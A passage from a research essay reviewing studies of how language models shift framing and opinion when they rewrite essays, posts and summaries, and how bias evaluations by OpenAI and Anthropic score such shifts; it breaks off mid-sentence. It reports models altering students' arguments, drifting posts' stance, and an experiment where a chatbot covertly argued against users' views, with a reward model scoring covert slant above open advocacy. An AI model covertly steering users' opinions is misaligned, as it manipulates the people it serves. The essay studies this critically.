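An edit reproduced by Abdulhai and colleagues shows how a change of wording can change the framing. In 2021, a student wrote an essay in favour of self-driving cars that mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". When GPT-5-mini revised the essay, this became "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". Both versions support self-driving cars, but the revised phrase omits the woman and presents the car only as involved in a collision, without using the passive voice.

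This is a change of framing by the agency test. The acceptance test gives the same result, since a critic of self-driving cars would probably want the woman put back in the sentence, while a manufacturer might object to "at the hands of". Judging whether the model favours self-driving cars in general requires the consistency test, which needs more than one essay.

### When models edit opinions

Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 such essays, some for and some against self-driving cars, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which could call for changes in content.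 But the feedback can't fully explain the differences, because the models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more without it.

Some edits changed the argument but not the conclusion. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* do not outweigh the *benefits*, but still concluded that America was not ready. A test that recorded only the conclusion would show no change. This edit goes beyond framing in the narrow sense, though, because it reversed a claim, and the argument now makes little sense.

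In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among those who relied on it heavily than in the group without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the essays written without access had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

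This is a change of position, not of framing, and it supports the inseparability view more than the separation view. But participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access to the model with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect, since 12 of the 55 refused to let the model write any of their essay.

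In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for shifts in a text's stance that didn't switch its side. They had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the main analysis, they kept only rewrites on the same side of 0.5 as the original, because a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted their own view.

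The rewrites still drifted, and mostly in the same directions across models. When Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where the shift was towards "against". A summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, reports that models also tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and to push against the death penalty. The rewrites did not always match the opinions the models gave when asked directly. The models expressed a positive view of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

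The stated side stayed fixed while the wording moved in a consistent direction, which looks a good deal like framing. But Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated the score from how closely a text resembles typical posts for and against the topic, so it measures framing and opinion only indirectly. A higher score could reflect a stronger endorsement, a vocabulary that supporters use, or just a more cheerful tone.

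Tone is a plausible explanation for the drift. The Twitter topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a shift in favour of both looks more like a taste for positive wording than a political preference. Tone might also explain the result on atheism, if the posts against it include many warm expressions of faith. It does not obviously explain the shift against the death penalty. Someone could test for tone using *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, in which Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) labelled tweets from the same collection for both stance and sentiment. They point out that a person can express the same stance in positive or negative language. If the drift disappeared among posts whose sentiment stayed the same after editing, tone would explain most of it.

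### How a small shift could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated what happens when many people use such a model. In the simulation, each person $i$ has an opinion $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and updates it at every step:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f\big(x_j(t)\big)$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is person $i$'s original opinion, and $\lambda_i$ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to the opinions they see, and $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$. The function $f$ is the AI edit, so when person $j$ holds opinion $x_j$, others see $f(x_j)$.

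In a simple version, the edit pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$, so that $f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$. If everyone uses the model, everyone is equally stubborn and each person exerts as much total influence as any other, then

$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off shift}$$

where the one-off shift is the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once.

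For example, suppose the average opinion is 0.40 and the edit moves each post a fifth of the way towards 0.70, so that $m = 0.8$. One round of editing raises the average expressed opinion by 0.06, to 0.46, which is still against. If people keep a weight of only 0.1 on their original opinions, the multiplier is about 3.2 and the average opinion settles near 0.59, which is in favour. If they keep a weight of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.83 and the average settles at 0.45. The bias builds up only if people are open enough to each other's opinions.

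Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits estimated from Gemma's rewrites. When 60 percent of users adopted the model, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, the largest multiplier in any setting they tried. The simulation also assumes that readers absorb the score of an edited post as an opinion. If the score partly reflects a cheerful tone, a more cheerful tone alone would shift readers' simulated opinions.

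### Why the studies disagree about meaning

Sourati and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about meaning, though not about style. They observed most of their 880,000 texts (stories, news articles and research abstracts) over time and had models rewrite only several thousand. In most comparisons, rewriting made the texts more alike in writing complexity, a measure that combines variety of vocabulary with sentence structure. They report that the core meaning survived, based mainly on 87 percent of the rewrites having a similarity score above 0.95.

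This score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two texts. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. A score of 0.95 does not mean that 95 percent of the meaning remains. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared scores from six embedding models with human ratings of similarity from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs that scored about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one model and 0.19 with another. Tacheny did not test the embedding model that Sourati and colleagues used, so it is unclear how similar people would find two texts that it scores at 0.95.

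A high score doesn't even guarantee that two texts take the same position. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used embedding models to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim. In one test, 39.7 percent of the results from the best of the three models were on the right topic but took the wrong side. They conclude that such models mostly match topics and largely ignore stance. The score could therefore miss a reversed opinion, and it would very probably miss the removal of a woman from a sentence about a collision.

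Sourati and colleagues also checked by hand, but only on 20 pairs of texts from Reddit, where the sources were stories. Four of the researchers rated how similar the information was, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3. The top rating allowed minor differences, which could include a change of framing. Stories like the one about someone strapped to a wooden chair also take no position on a public issue that a rewrite could remove.

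Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings too, but they looked at the direction in which texts moved. This matters because a similarity score has no direction. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of 0.95, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.95)} \approx 0.32$$

compared with 1.41 for two embeddings at right angles. When a thousand rewrites each move by 0.32 in random directions, the average text stays almost where it was. When they all move the same way, the average moves by 0.32, although every similarity score is still 0.95. So both groups can be right about their measurements: each rewrite may stay close to its original while the whole collection drifts. But embeddings respond to style as well as content, so a shared direction doesn't prove that the models changed what people meant.

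The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement about edited texts. It doesn't explain the grammar edit that reversed a student's claim, or the rise in neutral essays about money that Abdulhai and colleagues found by having GPT-4o judge each essay's stance. Differences in the texts and tasks probably matter more for those results. A model has more chance to change a position when it helps write an opinion essay than when it polishes a story.

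Sourati and colleagues found a hint of political drift in wording. They trained classifiers to predict US Congress members' party from their speeches. After models rewrote the speeches, the classifiers labelled speakers as Democrats more often, even when they were Republicans. If the models had replaced Republican terms with Democratic ones, that would be a change of framing. But the classifiers were only moderately accurate on the original speeches, which date back as far as the 1870s, so the change in labels may have come from more modern or formal English instead of partisan terms.

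### What the rewriting studies leave open about causes

The three rewriting studies and the studies of animals and nature all tested finished models, so none of them isolates preference training as the cause. The rewriting studies also offer different explanations. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that training on human approval teaches models to write whatever most people find convincing, which they compare to clickbait. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that models drift in similar directions because they learned from much the same internet text. Sourati and colleagues blame both pre-training and the tastes of a limited group of annotators.

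Some slants come from a product's written instructions rather than from training. When Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the Grok model explains users' posts, Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They then removed the feature's four written guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. Researchers who compare finished products can mistake the effect of such an instruction for an effect of training.

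## What framing does to readers

A change in a model's framing matters mainly for its effect on readers. Experiments show that framing can change what readers choose, whom they blame and which policies they support, but the effects vary greatly in size. Few of these experiments hold the stated position fixed, and none appears to compare a model's answers before and after preference training.

### Lives saved and lives lost

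The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine a disease that threatens to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. This is equivalence framing because the outcomes are identical in both versions. In the group that read about lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22 percent in the group that read about deaths.

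Large replications have also found the effect, though it was smaller. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page on replication, reports that 36 laboratories in the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, puts the project's result at $d = 0.60$. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A later study of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

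The psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. He tested this by adding the word "exactly". Simmons and Nelson (2013) report his results in *Exactly*, alongside those of their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the experiment with his students.

| Experiment | Chose the certain option, "saved" version | Chose the certain option, "die" version |
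|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, original wording | 72% | 22% |
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% |

Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction in his experiment was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated his procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with "exactly".

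Another change to the wording does remove the effect. Kühberger reports from several experiments that if the certain option states that 200 people will be saved *and 400 will not*, people choose much the same way in both versions. So even this textbook case of equivalence framing depends on an omission. Readers could subtract to find the missing number, but many evidently do not take it into account.

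The effect can also fail for reasons that are harder to identify. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) describes a version about COVID-19 restrictions that 1,000 Americans answered in 2020. The two framings differed by only about five percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The "saved" version referred to saving "200 of those 600 people", which may have made the arithmetic more obvious, but the "die" version had no such change and its results differed more from the original ones. Gaines also compared the result with 11 other estimates from the same year, most of which were at least as large as the Many Labs effect. The failure is therefore an exception, and it is unclear whether the question's realism caused it.

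The disease problem is a poor guide to how much the dam answers would affect readers, because its participants choose immediately between two options they know nothing else about, and the words "saved" and "die" are very emotive. Kühberger reports much weaker effects for persuasive messages that stress the gains from doing something or the losses from not doing it, with a $d$ of about 0.10 in earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). For food, one meta-analysis found that positive labels such as "lean" had a strong effect on attitudes ($d = 0.82$) but almost none on intentions ($d = 0.05$). The effect of such labels also shrinks or disappears once people have tasted the food. Similarly, the dam answers may have less influence on someone who lives beside the river than on someone who has never heard of it.

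Kühberger also argues that framing effects need not be irrational, since a writer's choice between equivalent wordings can be a hint. The hint is less reliable when a model wrote the sentence. If the wording became more common because it happened to appear in the chosen answers of a preference dataset, it may not reflect any judgement about the matter, but a reader will probably assume it does.

### Metaphors and missing agents

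Evidence on metaphor is more relevant to a phrase like "water resources", but it is also more disputed. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. In one experiment, the reports differed by a single word. Seventy-one percent of those who read that crime was a "beast" proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 percent of those who read that it was a "virus". The others proposed social reforms. Few participants in these studies thought the metaphor had influenced them. The metaphor had no clear effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it worked by affecting how people read the rest.

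Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. They added a version without a metaphor, removed other phrases that supported the metaphors, and in two experiments asked for people's policy preferences before as well as after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime, so researchers needed to recheck which policies people regarded as enforcement and which as reform.

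The reply makes it plausible that the effect is real but small enough for a shift in general opinion to hide it. An older meta-analysis of metaphor and persuasion (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) also found a small effect. Metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with a correlation of about 0.07 (a $d$ of about 0.14).

Whether a sentence says who did something seems to affect blame more consistently. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), Caitlin Fausey and Boroditsky gave people one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In the first, a woman knocked over a candle, and in the second, the candle toppled. Readers of the first account blamed her more and wanted her to pay about a third more towards the damage. Another of their studies used the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which Justin Timberlake pulled away part of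 Janet Jackson's costume. People proposed a larger fine if they read that he ripped the costume than if they read that the costume ripped, even when they had also watched the video.

The result with the video shows that wording can affect blame even when the reader knows who acted. The acceptance test gives a plausible explanation, since Timberlake's lawyer would surely prefer "the costume ripped".

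Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues found a similar effect in news about killings by police in *Officer-Involved* (2022). In American television news from 2013 to 2019, they found that reports of killings by police used passives, nominalizations and intransitive verbs more often than reports of killings by civilians did. In an online experiment, people who read a story with these constructions were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible and less likely to demand a penalty. The wording mattered more when the story did not report that the dead person had been armed.

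Instruct models use these same constructions at unusual rates, so this is the human evidence most relevant to changes in a model's grammar. It also counts against the style view, which holds that formal prose doesn't change readers' views of an issue. But the experiments used sentences in which responsibility was the central question. The phrase "the implementation of the policy" in a model's answer about tax forms will probably not change whom readers blame.

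### What happened when a newswire dropped a term

Laboratory experiments measure opinions minutes after people read a text. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) tested whether a single term can affect public opinion in ordinary life. In April 2013 the Associated Press, whose reports many American newspapers print with few or no changes, abruptly stopped recommending the term "illegal immigrant" and banned it from its own reports. The paper estimated how this change affected readers' views of immigration policy.

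Comparing opinion before and after the ban would not be enough, because many other things influenced views on immigration in those years. Djourelova therefore also compared places. Some counties have newspapers that rely heavily on AP copy and others do not, so the ban should have changed the language more in the first group. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{high AP}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{low AP}}$$

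where each term is the share of people who support a policy. If support fell by 3.0 points in the high-AP counties and by 2.2 in the others, the estimate would be −0.8. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Anything that changed opinion equally everywhere drops out, and so does any lasting difference between the counties. The design assumes that without the ban, opinion would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

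The first step was to check that the language had changed. The term virtually disappeared from AP reports, according to *The power of word choice* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Djourelova's *Media persuasion through slanted language*, an earlier version of the work, reported that articles containing the term fell by 28 percent in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to other outlets.

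Opinion then changed slightly. After the ban, support for increasing border security was 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much a county's newspapers relied on the AP, or about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Views on related policies, such as fining firms that employ unauthorized immigrants, changed similarly, but views on healthcare and gay marriage did not. The effect was concentrated among moderates and in places with few immigrants.

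Djourelova also repeated the analysis using reliance on Reuters, another agency, which changed its language later and less abruptly, and found no effect. If people in AP-reliant counties had been growing more liberal on immigration for some other reason, Reuters-reliant counties might well have shown the same trend.

This is probably the best available evidence that framing drift in a widely used source would affect readers. By Djourelova's measures, the AP published as much about immigration as before, and its reports were otherwise no more favourable in tone and no closer to one party's language. The unchanged volume matters because more coverage can itself affect attitudes. A study of French television, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Covering immigration is a mixed bag* (2025), found that more coverage of immigration pushed moderates towards both extremes, mainly by reminding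 them of prejudices they already had.

The AP case is an imperfect match, though, because the agency mostly complied by leaving out direct references to legal status rather than substituting another term. Readers therefore lost information as well as a label. In the terms used for the dam answers, this was closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing.

The 0.8 points is the effect on the whole population of AP-reliant counties. Many residents never opened a local newspaper, and many papers kept using the term, so the effect on regular readers whose paper did change could be several times larger. But a developer who wanted to predict the consequences of changing a popular model's vocabulary would need the population figure, which is small.

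### Writing and reading with AI

Most experiments on AI text change the position the text takes as well as its framing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One third wrote alone, and the rest received suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

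In their posts, people with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, even though participants wrote an average of 63 percent of their sentences without help from the model. The effect on their opinions was smaller. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group ($d = 0.22$). The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way by about as much ($d = 0.19$).

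The two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, so using an assistant cannot by itself explain the result. The survey came right after the task, so it is unclear how long the shift lasted. Participants also rarely noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. If people miss the slant when an assistant argues for one side in nearly every sentence, they are unlikely to notice it when an assistant only uses certain nouns more often.

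*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which users' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect extends to more contentious subjects than social media.

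Reading alone can also shift people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a publicly debated topic. Their attitudes moved towards the summary's stance, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. Stressing benefits or harms is emphasis framing, but the paper also treats each summary as having a stance, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of framing from the effect of stance.

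*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of framing alone. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for either an ordinary summary or one with a liberal or conservative slant. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

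| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summary thus had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, although nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone. The effect was still small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the ordinary summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summary had no effect.

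Shu and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the model, but the experiment shows only that the two sources differ. Wikipedia's summaries could have a conservative slant that GPT-4o's lack. The summaries also differed in which facts they included, so the experiment tested emphasis as well as wording. It covered only two events, which limits how far the result generalizes, although the researchers also found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events. The study doesn't show whether the slant came from preference training, because the researchers tested only the finished model.

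### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest experiment so far gives little support to the idea that months of daily use would shift opinion much further than the 0.14 standard deviations that a few paragraphs can. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service similar to the commercial ones and paid people to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. One group's chatbot secretly began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

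| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The one-point shift is indistinguishable from zero. The shift of 0.034, which combines three questions, is just about distinguishable from it.

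One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more opportunities. Rarity partly explains the small effect, but even among users who encountered the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

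The experiment tested covert argument for a position, not a change of framing with positions held fixed. A chatbot with a new framing would use it whenever the topic came up, without having to steer the conversation there, and the word "resource" can come up in conversations about fishing, holidays or office budgets. People would therefore encounter the framing more often than the arguments about basic income, though each instance would presumably affect them less than an argument.

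A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to framing. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a more positive picture and others a balanced one. The positive picture moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60 percent of the original effect. This again resembles the modest effects in other studies of AI text, at least when people discuss the topic.

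Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues then used a reward model, as a stand-in for users' preferences, to score covert and overt replies to the same 437 messages. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A single reward model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that preference training would discourage open advocacy more than a covert slant.

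### Do small effects add up?

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* makes the common argument that small effects matter because a slight bias can have large consequences when a model repeats it in billions of interactions. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the history experiment, Karell adds that modest effects could compound for someone who often uses chatbots to look up facts. The first claim is about the number of people affected, while Karell's is about repeated exposure.

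A small framing effect can change the result of a close vote if many voters rely on models that share the framing. Suppose half of an electorate relies on such models, and the framing lowers support for a proposal among those people by one percentage point. Overall support falls by half a point, which would defeat a referendum that would otherwise have passed with 50.3 percent, but would not change most results. The average effect per person doesn't grow with the number of people reached. But if the models all lean the same way, their effects don't cancel out, whereas the slants of a thousand columnists may partly offset one another.

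The claim about repetition depends on how quickly each effect fades. If every week of exposure adds an effect $e$, and a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives to the next week, the total approaches

$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

In the social media experiment, 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks, which means about 84 percent carried over from each week to the next. At that rate, weekly exposure would eventually produce about 6.4 times the effect of one week. If the history summaries' effect of 0.14 standard deviations built up the same way, it would reach about 0.9, more than twice the effect of the openly persuasive conversation.

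That is hard to believe, and the main experiment showed no sign of such growth. Weekly surveys found no upward trend. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Most of the effect may come from people's first few encounters with an idea. In the simulation by Tsirtsis and colleagues, small shifts build up because people also influence one another, which an experiment on separate individuals would largely miss.

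In *Real, but Limited* (2022), Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were smaller when people saw competing frames. Similarly, the framing effect in the disease problem disappears when a sentence states both how many people are saved and how many die.

But competing frames can cancel out only if readers see both, as they usually do on gun control or abortion. Nobody campaigns against the phrase "water resources", so a reader may never see the river described in a competing way. Competition therefore protects readers least from framings that both sides of a dispute accept, such as calling animals "livestock". Researchers have also tested these framings the least, because they usually study issues that divide voters.

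Some commentators doubt that laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that models' ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that this influence has not happened, even though models now out-persuade expert humans in studies. These arguments are a good reason to discount forecasts based on paid conversations, but a weaker reason to dismiss framing drift, which would involve no campaign to discover and might shift opinion by less than a point.

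The newswire case suggests that such a shift would be hard to detect. People in AP-reliant counties could still read other papers, watch television and argue with their neighbours, so the 0.8 points is the effect that remained despite those other influences. Detecting it required a policy change with a known date, a survey large enough to compare counties, and a second agency as a check. If a developer releases a new version of a model to everyone at once, there is no group of readers still seeing the old wording to compare against.

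## Whether tests of stated opinions miss changes of framing

It is much easier for a developer to notice a change of framing before releasing a model than to trace its effects on public opinion afterwards. But a test that records only which side a model takes cannot detect such a change, because the model takes the same side before and after. The political-bias evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025 can catch some loaded wording and lopsided emphasis, mainly when they favour one political side. Audits that score framing directly can catch more, but each detects only the kind of framing its designers chose to measure.

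### What each kind of test scores

Suppose a developer asks two versions of a model whether to abolish the inheritance tax. The earlier version answers, "Yes. The inheritance tax discourages families from saving." The later one answers, "Yes. The death tax punishes families for saving." Both answers support abolition for much the same reason, but few defenders of the tax would accept the second wording.

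A questionnaire is the simplest way to test a model's opinions. The Political Compass Test, one of the most common, has 62 statements, and the respondent strongly agrees, agrees, disagrees or strongly disagrees with each. The answers place the respondent between −10 and 10 on an economic axis and on a social axis. Both versions of the model would agree with a statement that the tax should be abolished. If they only pick an option, they write no prose, so their framing can't affect the result. The questionnaire also supplies the vocabulary, so if a statement says "inheritance tax", the test can't show that one version would have said "death tax" if left to choose.

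Other tests let the model write freely and then attach a label to what it wrote. Nadeem and colleagues used the Political Compass this way. They asked each model for its complete opinion on every statement, and a classifier estimated how confident it was in each of the four labels. The score for an answer is

$$S = w_k\, c_k, \qquad w_k \in \{10,\ 5,\ -5,\ -10\}$$

where $k$ is the label with the highest confidence, $c_k$ is that confidence, and the weights run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If the classifier is 80 percent confident that the first tax answer agrees with the statement and 90 percent confident about the second, the scores are 4.0 and 4.5. Rounding to the nearest category then turns both into "agree". GPT-4o's labels in the study by Bhatia and colleagues would be identical too.

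The unrounded score has a different problem, because it combines the strength of the answer's agreement with the classifier's confidence. A "strongly agree" at 45 percent confidence scores 4.5, which is less than an "agree" at 95 percent. A model that starts to write in a more hedged or formal way could therefore get a different score without changing its position. The change in wording would then look like a change of opinion, and the developer would look for the cause in the wrong place.

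Some tests would miss even a real change of position. Nadeem and colleagues collected one answer per prompt with deterministic decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models' stated preferences with those revealed by their choices, used nearly the same setting to make its results repeatable. With deterministic decoding, a model that supports abolition with 55 percent probability and one that supports it with 95 percent probability would both answer yes every time. To show that positions have stayed the same, a test must sample many answers to each question.

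Another kind of test gives a model two opposed requests, such as an essay for abolishing a tax and an essay against it, and compares the responses. Because the instructions fix the positions, the score must depend on other features, such as evidence or tone, so it can reflect differences in framing.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes multiple-choice tests like the Political Compass for covering only a small part of everyday use. It also accepts the main premise of the separation view, that an answer can be biased in what it emphasizes, leaves out or implies even when each fact is correct.

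OpenAI's own evaluation has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. On the US border, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each answer for political bias from 0 (best) to 1, using five criteria that OpenAI calls axes.

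Three of the axes could detect framing. "User invalidation" covers language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, such as putting the user's phrase in scare quotes. "User escalation" covers language that mirrors and amplifies the stance in the prompt, and "asymmetric coverage" covers answers that emphasize one legitimate perspective or omit others. The other two axes are personal political opinions, which concerns whether the model takes a position, and refusals, which concerns whether it answers at all.

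Escalation and invalidation both compare the answer with the user's own language, so they can miss slanted wording that the model introduces itself. A model escalates if a user complains about the "death tax" and it complains more loudly. But if a user asks a neutral question about inheritance tax and the model introduces the term "death tax", the prompt contains no slant to amplify. The grader might still flag the answer under asymmetric coverage, but this is hard to predict because the published version of its instructions omits the details of every axis.

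OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its earlier models, including GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). It also breaks the results down by axis, so a developer who saw asymmetric coverage rise while personal opinions did not would have some evidence of framing drift. Small changes would be hard to interpret, though, because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero.

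OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This is weak evidence about framing because the figure covers all traffic, and the company attributes it partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. An answer about irrigation that calls a river a water resource would also presumably count as unbiased.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

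Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories and jokes as well as direct questions, so the test covers more kinds of writing than a questionnaire does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing perspectives, and refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent on even-handedness, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

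According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader compares arguments and opinions on their evidence and persuasiveness, which includes emotional resonance, rhetorical devices and tone. It compares explanations on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy. The grader then decides whether one answer is better or the two are similarly helpful. If a model argued against the "death tax" with passion and defended the "inheritance tax" in dry prose, the grader could well detect the difference.

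A test that looks for differences between paired answers cannot find a framing that both answers share. If a model calls the estate tax the "death tax" in essays for and against it, the essays could be equally well argued and equally vivid, even though the model has used one side's name for the tax throughout. The same is true of two essays for and against a dam that both discuss "the development of water resources".

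Anthropic's scoring method also hides some smaller changes. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs for which the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. If an update lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.60 on every pair, the score would stay at 100 percent. The measure of opposing perspectives averages the two answers in a pair. A model that adds many caveats to its case for gun control and none to its case for gun rights, which is a standard example of slanted framing, can therefore get the same result as a model that hedges moderately in both. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers could recover the underlying probabilities and compare the two sides, at least if their grader outputs its probabilities.

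How reliable is the grader? Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, which sounds impressive, but most pairs are even-handed, so two careless graders would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

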